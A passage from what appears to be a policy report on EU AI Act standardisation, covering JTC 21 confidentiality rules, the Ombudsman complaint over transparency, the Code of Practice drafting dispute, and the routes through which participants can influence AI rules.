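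| Too many references | A small firm would have to buy and read a stack of other standards. | Keep only the references that the test needs. |
| An unstable reference | The clause relies on a draft or undated standard. | Refer to a published, dated edition. |

The last of these problems could delay the risk management standard, prEN 18228. Its only normative reference is the draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, which is due for publication in May 2027. Under the European Commission's 2016 procedure, clauses that support legal requirements must not refer to drafts when a standard reaches its final assessment. If the Commission applies that rule here, JTC 21 will have to publish the other standard first or remove the reference.

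## Confidentiality rules and outside scrutiny

CEN and CENELEC allow people who draft clauses in JTC 21 to share some of their work with colleagues, funders or the press, but they keep working drafts, minutes and the names of other experts inside the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory challenged this secrecy in a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who decided the case in November 2026.

### What participants must keep confidential

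Under the internal regulations, working documents "should not be made available" to anyone outside the organisations that take part in CEN and CENELEC's work. This presumably covers drafts before the public enquiry, comment tables, agendas and minutes. CEN-CENELEC cites this provision as its confidentiality rule in an annex to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, so participants shouldn't treat it as only a recommendation, even though that is what "should" means in a standard.

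Experts also assign CEN and CENELEC the exploitation rights in their contributions, for the benefit of the national bodies that sell the standards. They can keep using their own text as long as this does not harm the exploitation of the common work. Company employees should get their employer's permission before submitting an internal test protocol, because the employer probably owns the copyright.

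The code of conduct forbids experts from revealing the identity or affiliation of other participants without their consent "when using information received but not included in official minutes". This resembles the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear at a meeting but may not reveal who said it. The exception for official minutes is of little use to outsiders, because the minutes stay on the committee's platform.

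A national body that appoints an expert can presumably withdraw the appointment after a serious breach. Even after a minor breach, the expert could lose the trust of colleagues whose support they need for consensus.

### Publishing, briefing funders and talking to the press

The table applies these rules to common situations. It is an interpretation, and a national body may be stricter.

| Situation | Probably allowed | Probably a breach |
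|---|---|---|
| Publishing your own proposal | Your wording and your reasons | The surrounding text of a working draft, or the editor's answer |
| Briefing a funder | Your hours, your proposals and the public status of the project | Forwarding drafts or minutes, or naming the expert who opposed you |
| Speaking to a journalist | Your own opinion, and explanations of public documents | Confirming who attends and whom they work for |
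| Asking an outside specialist for help | A question about your own clause | Sending the working draft |
| Discussing a draft during its public enquiry | Criticism with short quotations | Posting the whole file online |

It is safest to publish a proposal before submitting it. The Oxford memo on safety frameworks, for example, made its recommendations public before they were submitted. Once an editor has merged a proposal with other people's text, its author should wait for the enquiry draft before showing anyone the merged text. This delay is inconvenient for anyone who has to report to a funder every six months.

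The rules leave some doubt about whether experts may paraphrase. They restrict documents, but the code seems to let experts use what they hear, so an expert could perhaps tell a funder that the group is discussing tests for long conversations. ETUC's newsletter reports comment numbers, deadlines and even disputes, and its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) covered a delivery calendar presented at the Copenhagen plenary. But JTC 21's Inclusiveness task group helps issue the newsletter, so an individual expert can't assume the same freedom and should ask the convenor first.

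It is also unclear who counts as part of a cooperating body. A national mirror committee clearly does, but an expert's colleague who is not registered with any committee may not, so sharing a working draft with that colleague could count as disclosure. Uploading the draft to a commercial chatbot could too. An expert who needs to do either is safer getting the national body's answer in writing first.

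Many participants mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn. Repeating what they have published about themselves should be safe, but confirming a name from the committee's member list would not be. Participants can also disclose their own employer and funders, unless a contract prevents it.

An expert may discover that several delegates from different countries work for the same company. Naming them to a journalist would probably breach the code, but the expert could raise the matter with the convenor, their own national body or the Commission's observers, some of whom already have access to the committee's documents.

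### The complaint of July 2025

Corporate Europe Observatory began by asking the Commission, in May 2025, for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of WG 2. It made the request under Regulation 1049/2001, which lets the public request documents that EU institutions hold. The Commission replied in August that the responsible department did not have the documents.

However, five officials in the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit, and a few elsewhere, can open JTC 21's folders on the CEN-CENELEC platform. The committee uploads its minutes there after each meeting, as the European Commission (2025) told the group in January. The Commission maintains that CEN-CENELEC holds these documents. A court might have rejected this distinction between having access to documents and holding them, but the group never asked the Commission to review its answer, which is normally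 necessary before going to court.

By then the group had already complained to the Ombudsman, on 16 July. It wanted the Commission to:

- publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards
- ensure that consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent
- make minutes and working documents public
- improve the balance of interests on the committee, which the group considers dominated by large companies.

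Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contained 13 questions for the Commission. In it, she pointed out that CEN and CENELEC would have to make broad discretionary choices about safety and fundamental rights, as well as technical ones. She also questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content of standards or how the standards bodies produce them, which she found hard to reconcile with recent case law.

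### Whether a draft standard is part of EU law

The case law consists mainly of two judgments by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over defective building material in Ireland, the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private organisation writes it. It also said that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring" and check the final drafts. The Commission has since revised its template for standardisation requests, written guidance for the officials who assess standards, and moved references to harmonised standards from the information series of the Official Journal to the legislation series.

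In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits wanted free access to several harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. Under Regulation 1049/2001, the Commission must refuse a request if granting it would harm commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Court found such an interest because people must have free access to the law.

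Corporate Europe Observatory extends these judgments to the drafting process:

1. Harmonised standards form part of EU law.
2. The principles of openness and transparency must therefore apply to their development.
3. The Commission plays a central role in the system, so it must ensure that the process follows these principles.
4. AI standards affect fundamental rights, so there is an overriding public interest in knowing whom the drafters work for.

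The European Commission accepts the first step only for standards it has cited. Its own argument, in a reply of 12 February 2026, runs as follows:

1. A standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal publishes its reference.
2. A draft is therefore not yet part of EU law, and neither are minutes, agendas or experts' contributions.
3. The overriding public interest that the Court found in 2024 does not apply to them.
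4. Disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests, so the Commission must refuse it.

The public could still have an overriding interest in seeing a draft standard, even though the Commission is right that a draft gives no presumption of conformity. EU rules on access to documents cover draft legislation, which is not yet law either. The European Ombudsman noted in April 2026 that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

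The second step in Corporate Europe Observatory's argument is also open to doubt, because the Court required free access to finished standards but did not require private bodies to draft them in public. Only a new judgment could settle the question.

The commercial argument for confidentiality is more convincing for drafts than for names. Someone who has a nearly final draft may not buy the standard, but a list of employers wouldn't replace anything CEN-CENELEC sells. Data protection is a better reason for withholding names, but publishing the number of experts from each organisation would largely avoid that problem.

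In February 2026 the Commission had not yet cited any standard under the AI Act. On 14 October it cited EN 18286, the quality management standard, so by its own reasoning it must now disclose the text to anyone who requests it. Readers may still need permission to republish the text, and the argument for keeping the minutes secret is unchanged.

### Expert-group rules and conflicts of interest

Corporate Europe Observatory also wants JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise on laws and policies. The Commission objects that members of these groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, so the rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems. The Commission adds that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies whose organisation is an internal matter.

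There is a good argument against copying the expert-group rules unchanged. Their conflict-of-interest provisions apply to people appointed in a personal capacity, which is also how experts formally serve in JTC 21's working groups. An engineer from an AI developer could hardly declare that they have no interest in a standard on AI.

But companies can belong to the Commission's expert groups as organisations, and a public register lists them. JTC 21 could publish affiliations in the same way without excluding anyone. In its reply, the Commission says only that the effect of disclosure on CEN-CENELEC's business model would need to be assessed. It doesn't explain how publishing affiliations would reduce the income from standards.

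Disclosure also has drawbacks. Consultants may have promised their clients confidentiality, and some experts may fear pressure from campaigners or employers. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the number of experts from each organisation and require consultants to name only the clients who pay for their standards work. Naming those clients would also help settle whether to count consultants as industry members of the committee. Safety-focused participants would likewise have to name the foundations that fund them.

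Transparency would not settle whether a standards committee should decide such questions at all. In *Standardised bias*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) describe a dilemma that other scholars have raised about standards on bias. CEN and CENELEC arguably lack the legitimacy to settle the contested questions themselves, but if they seek consensus among groups with conflicting interests, they may never reach it. Davis and Schmidt add that criticising lawmakers for leaving these questions to standards bodies is easier than finding an alternative within the EU's system.

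### What the Ombudsman decided

On 25 November 2026 Anjinho closed the case, finding no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's published summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also noted its work to increase civil-society participation.

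However, she encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies more transparent, and issued "a series of suggestions". The summary does not list them, so it doesn't show whether she asked for public minutes or a public member list. Two days later, the European Ombudsman published a news item headlined *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The full decision, case 1974/2025/MIK, is the place to look for specific suggestions.

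The Commission can apply some pressure. Its standardisation request obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have helped small firms and societal stakeholders to take part. The Commission could publish these reports or ask for more detail in future ones. A journalist or researcher could also request them under Regulation 1049/2001. It would be hard for the Commission to claim that it doesn't hold the reports, since they are addressed to it, but it might still refuse access by citing commercial interests.

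The Ombudsman cannot force an institution to follow a suggestion. Anjinho said that EU institutions followed 78% of the office's suggestions and 89% of its proposals, according to Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026). A suggestion to open up standard-setting may be less likely to succeed, because CEN and CENELEC can refuse a Commission request to be more open.

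### Formal objections after citation

The Commission points to formal objections as another safeguard. Under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, a member state or the European Parliament can object if it believes a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep the standard's reference in the Official Journal, keep it with a restriction, or withdraw it. If it withdraws the reference, companies that follow the standard lose the presumption of conformity.

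A non-profit cannot file a formal objection itself. It has to persuade a government or the Parliament to file one, and the argument must concern the law. For example, an objection to EN 18286 would have to show that a provider could follow the standard and still fall short of Article 17 of the AI Act. Arguing that the standard should require better incident procedures would not be enough. A good objection would name the legal requirement, the clause meant to cover it, and a realistic situation that the clause fails to cover.

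The procedure also cannot add a missing test to a standard. The Commission can only limit or remove the standard's legal effect, and JTC 21 would then have to revise the text. The Commission could fill the gap with common specifications, but in February 2026 it had no plans to write any for the AI Act. It said it would reconsider if finished standards proved deficient. For a participant, an objection is therefore a last resort, useful mainly when a standard would let companies claim compliance with a requirement that the standard barely addresses.

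### The revision of Regulation 1025/2012

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it, and the current rules apply until a new regulation takes effect. By then, JTC 21 will probably have finished several more standards for the AI Act.

According to The Brussels Times, the proposal would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to ensure participation by small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities. It would also introduce transparency and accountability requirements. A participant who wants these to cover experts' affiliations or meeting minutes can check the text of the proposal and, if necessary, suggest an amendment to members of the Parliament or a national ministry. They can cite the Ombudsman's recent decision in support.

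The proposal would also require national bodies to reduce participation costs for small and medium-sized firms, as Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) reports. This might help a self-employed researcher but not a charity. Performance indicators and a digital platform would track standards work in real time. If the public could see the platform, outsiders would no longer have to piece together the timetable from newsletters and national catalogues.

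Free access to finished standards would be the most tangible change. According to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an din costurile*, the proposal would make all harmonised standards, about 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards, free online. This would help small groups check a published text against their comments. The free access would not extend to working drafts, and experts might still have to buy international standards that a draft refers to.

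Standards bodies earn money from selling standards, so if everyone could read them for free, someone would have to replace the lost income. If national bodies did this by raising their participation fees, researchers and non-profits could end up paying more to help draft standards.

The small-business association SMEUnited warns in a press release, *New Standardisation Regulation* (EUbusiness, 2026), that the proposal could reduce small firms' role in standardisation to supporting EU legislation. This would matter less to most safety-focused participants, because they join mainly to influence standards that support a law.

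## Judging whether participation changed anything

A clause can match a participant's proposal even if the participant had no effect on it, because another country, the editor or the Commission may have wanted the same change. Judging influence requires following the wording from the first proposal to the published standard and estimating what would have happened without the proposal.

### Tracing a proposal

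Suppose a participant wants providers to repeat their tests whenever a supplier changes the underlying model. They could trace the proposal in five steps:

1. Before submitting it, write down the date, the current text, the proposed wording and the chance, say 30%, that the standard would include something similar anyway. This estimate is hard to make honestly after a success.
2. Save the clause and the editor's answer from every draft. If "shall" becomes "should", or the clause moves to an informative annex, the proposal survives only as guidance.
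3. Look for other causes. Other countries or the Commission may have asked for the same change, or an international standard may already have contained it.
4. After publication, check whether the standard's annex links the clause to an article of the AI Act, and whether the Commission cited the standard without excluding that part.
5. Once the legal duties apply, ask providers whether they repeat their tests after a model update, and whether they did so before the standard existed.

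The third step can change the result a great deal. Imagine an expert who submits 20 comments, of which the working group accepts 12. Seven of the accepted comments only correct the language, and the other five make technical changes. Other countries also requested two of those five changes, and the Commission requested a third. The expert can plausibly claim the remaining two, although the acceptance rate was 60%. This count could be too low, because the expert may have persuaded the other countries to make their requests. Keeping notes of conversations as well as comments is therefore worthwhile.

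A participant with more proposals than time could choose at random which to submit, then compare how many submitted and withheld proposals appear in the standard. If four of ten submitted proposals appeared but only one of ten withheld ones did, submitting them would seem to have helped. But even if submitting made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of the submitted proposals would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so several participants would have to pool their results. The method is unsuitable for urgent safety proposals, since some would be withheld.

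The change in the definition of risk shows how hard it is to assign credit. Experts in JTC 21 challenged the ISO/IEC definition, but the Commission also opposed it and could have refused to cite a standard that used it. These experts probably sped up the change, but the committee would have had to make it eventually.

It is too early to take the fifth step for any requested standard. EN 18286 gained legal effect only in October 2026, and the first high-risk duties apply from December 2027. The Code of Practice has been in use for longer. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI has described how its safety and transparency work matches the Code. This description is useful evidence of what the company says it does, but it doesn't show what the Code changed, because OpenAI had a safety framework before the Code existed.

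Outside checks are also weak. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three non-profits point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example those about computing power and evaluation results.

### What confidentiality makes impossible to verify

Outsiders can compare the enquiry draft with the published standard, but they can't see the earlier drafts, comment tables or minutes, so they can't tell who first proposed a clause, who opposed it, or why the group changed it. They also can't tell whether a participant kept a bad clause out of the enquiry draft, which may be the most useful thing a participant does.

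Participants can see most of these documents but aren't allowed to publish them. Private conversations between delegates may leave no record, so even an insider can't fully explain why a country changed its position.

A funder could ask a second member of the same national mirror committee to check a participant's record, since that person can already read the documents. The checker should work for a different organisation and report only a conclusion, such as "two technical changes, probably due to this expert". Asking the national body's permission first would be sensible.

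The Code is easier to study because the Commission published its drafts. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs thanked participants for feedback that had led to "substantial changes". Comparing the drafts shows these changes but not whose feedback caused them.

### Evidence on under-represented groups

The main official evidence is the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025). The Commission judged the regulation "moderately effective" in increasing participation by small firms and civil society. But it said their real impact is "often considered limited", and that they often lack the resources, capacity and skills to take part effectively.

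*Evaluation study of the regulation (EU) 1025/2012 on European standardisation* (Bianchini, Gori and colleagues, 2025) drew its evidence from desk research, a public consultation, targeted surveys, interviews and a workshop. Commission slides in the Council of the European Union's *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025) list 253 responses to the public consultation and 50 to a consultation of industry. Both figures accompany results on the speed of standard-setting, and the slides give no numbers for the finding on influence.

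That finding seems to rest on people's opinions rather than on a comparison of comments with finished standards. People can overestimate or underestimate their influence. A group that needs funding has reason to stress how difficult its work is, but also to show funders some success.

The evaluation has firmer figures on how long standards take. Before the regulation, a harmonised standard took an estimated 9.5 to 11.8 years, not counting the time the Commission needed to cite it. The average is now 6.1 years, including citation. Almost all of the reduction came after drafting, because the standards organisations now submit finished standards to the Commission within about three months instead of 5.4 years. Drafting takes 3.1 years, which is within the earlier range of 2.9 to 5 years. The regulation has therefore not clearly shortened drafting, the stage that burdens small organisations most.

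The Annex III organisations' own accounts fit the Commission's finding:

- SBS's *Position Paper on the Evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012 on European standardisation* (2024) credits the regulation with making the system much more inclusive, but says small firms' interests are often still underrepresented.
- ANEC (2025) reports that its EU funding is about €400,000 lower in real terms than in 2007, although its work has grown.
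- ETUC's slides for committee officers, in the CEN-CENELEC deck, say that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part and that influencing content is challenging.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission says that all the activities it funds at these organisations have increased, including their participation in technical discussions. An increase in activity doesn't show whether it had any effect. The organisations believe that patchy participation at national level reduces their impact in Europe, which is plausible because only national bodies vote.

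Researchers studying AI standards have mostly looked at who takes part and what prevents others from joining. For example, *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that JTC 21's standards may favour large companies over citizens and small firms, but it infers this from the committee's membership. Nobody seems to have traced a large sample of civil-society comments to see which ones changed the finished standards, in Europe or at ISO. A researcher with access to the comment tables could compare how often committees accept technical comments from different groups on the same clauses. For now, there is good reason to think that civil-society groups have less influence than companies, but no estimate of how often they succeed.

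### Who shaped the Code of Practice

The AI Office opened drafting of the Code to a much wider group than a standards committee. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first plenary in September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. Participants could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks.

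Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation with the German campaign group LobbyControl, argues that this gave large technology companies a structural advantage. The two groups interviewed insiders and analysed lobbying papers. They found that 15 of the organisations reportedly invited to the workshops, nearly half, were US companies.

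About 350 other organisations had less access. They submitted questions in advance through an app, where participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Sources said participants could not comment or unmute themselves during meetings, which contradicts the Commission's description. Both accounts could be partly right, because participants could apply for speaking slots, though sometimes only before they had seen the document under discussion. Civil society had one workshop of its own, after the third draft. A participant from the rights group Article 19 said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

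The Commission did not answer the groups' questions before publication. It says it invited developers to dedicated workshops because the Code is mainly addressed to them, and that the AI Office was making these discussions transparent. Sources told the campaigners that other participants never received the promised minutes. Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

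The claim of privileged access is well supported, because the Commission confirms the separate workshops. It is harder to show that this access weakened the text. In the best example, Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask the chairs to move large-scale illegal discrimination to a list of optional risks, and the third draft put it there. This suggests influence, but the companies also argued that the Code went beyond the Act, and the chairs may have agreed. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US government was also pressing the Commission.

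The campaigners also criticised the consultancies that supported the AI Office. Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies all had business ties to model developers, and sources said they reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the campaigners then announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman. Intellera also worked on the evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012, though the finding that civil society has little impact is not favourable to industry.

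The dispute continued until drafting ended. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission in June of again giving a few leading US companies privileged access. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said that the final text was closer to Europe's innovation and economic goals than the first version, but that it still feared the Code would slow AI development. This suggests the text moved closer to what Google wanted, but not as far as the company had hoped.

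### Whether to stay in a weak process

Reporters Without Borders, which had raised concerns about deepfakes and propaganda, walked out of the Code's drafting. Others stayed because they feared the text would become even weaker if they left. One civil-society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying let others "rubber stamp" the process, but leaving might lower the minimum requirements.

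The presence of Annex III organisations on standards committees can also make the process look more inclusive, whatever effect they have on the drafts. When the Ombudsman asked which of these organisations take part in the work on AI, the Commission added that some hold leadership posts in JTC 21, naming SBS and ETUC.

ETUC also thinks some subjects should not go to a standards committee. In its slides, it cites ISO projects on workforce allocation and performance management as examples of the limits of standardisation, because employers and unions negotiate such matters directly. Joining a committee on these subjects could weaken the unions' argument that the committee should not decide them.

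But absence also does harm. SC 42's definition of risk, for example, went unchallenged for a long time. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that civil society should take part in AI standardisation in whatever form, and that Members of the European Parliament should also take part when standards concern fundamental rights.

Most safety-focused participants do better to stay while the text can still change, because JTC 21 can finish a standard without their consent and leaving puts little pressure on it. They should decide in advance which missing requirement would make the standard misleading, and put their objection on record if the committee refuses to include it. Once the text can no longer change, explaining the gap publicly will probably achieve more than attending another meeting.

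### Other ways to influence frontier-model rules

The Code of Practice applies most directly to frontier developers. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed.

Companies can influence the Code without a revision. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply it. In July 2026 the taskforce discussed monitoring after a model's release, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade article. The AI Office said that data on how people use a model can form part of the risk assessment. It also said that developers may rely on "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances. These clauses generally let developers accept a risk that other models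 already pose. A safety employee at a signatory could help shape such interpretations within months. Outsiders can send evidence to the AI Office, but they will have a better opportunity when it opens the Code for revision.

**Commission guidance** takes less time to influence. In 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems and final guidelines on transparency, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. It is now accepting comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for assessing how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. The Commission has also said it could issue guidance to fill gaps left by late standards. Following guidance gives no presumption of conformity, but a good consultation response may take only a few days to write.

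**Common specifications** would have more legal force. Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt them if it has requested a standard and the standards organisations have refused, missed the deadline or delivered an inadequate text. The Commission must also consult the Advisory Forum and expect that no suitable standard will be cited in the Official Journal within a reasonable period. Providers that follow the specifications gain a presumption of conformity.

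For high-risk systems, the missed deadline of August 2025 could justify common specifications, although the Commission had no plans to adopt any as of February 2026. For frontier models, the Commission would first have to request a standard, which it has not done. Sweden's National Board of Trade also warns in *Common Specifications* that copyright questions remain unresolved, and that extending common specifications to more laws before the standardisation reform could cause fragmentation.

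The Act's **advisory bodies** offer regular contact with the Commission. The Commission chose the Advisory Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants, and the Forum's remit includes standardisation, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. Non-profits hold 36 seats (21%), according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*. That is more than twice civil society's 9% share in the LinkedIn count of JTC 21, although the two categories differ slightly. ECNL, a civil-society group, adds that the selection took nine months, so the Forum missed the work on the Digital Omnibus. The Forum chose its co-chairs and adopted its rules only in November 2026.

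The Scientific Panel is closer to frontier safety. Its 60 independent experts advise on general-purpose models, systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. Members of both bodies serve two-year terms that began in 2026, so newcomers probably cannot get a seat before 2028, but they can send members a short paper on a question that either body is discussing. At its November meeting, the Forum considered AI agents as a possible topic.

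| Option | Better use of the next year if | Poor choice if |
|---|---|---|
| Work on a requested standard | You have a testable proposal for high-risk systems and can probably stay for a second year | You want to change only what frontier developers must do |
| Code of Practice | You work for a signatory, or the AI Office opens a revision | You are an outsider and no revision is under way |
| Commission guidance | A consultation covers your subject and you have evidence that officials lack | You need a requirement with a presumption of conformity |
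| Common specifications | The Commission announces that it will write them | You would spend the year asking for them on frontier models |
| Advisory bodies | You are already a member or work closely with one | You would have to wait for a seat |

One person can also combine these options in the same year. Committee work was estimated earlier at 224 hours, and a careful consultation response might take 20, so a committee expert could easily write two or three. An independent researcher interested only in frontier models would probably do better to skip the committee for now and publish work that the AI Office can use, such as a method for checking developers' evaluation results. The office is already enforcing the rules for these models. In November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how recent safety incidents had changed their risk assessments, and it will need some way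 to judge the answers.
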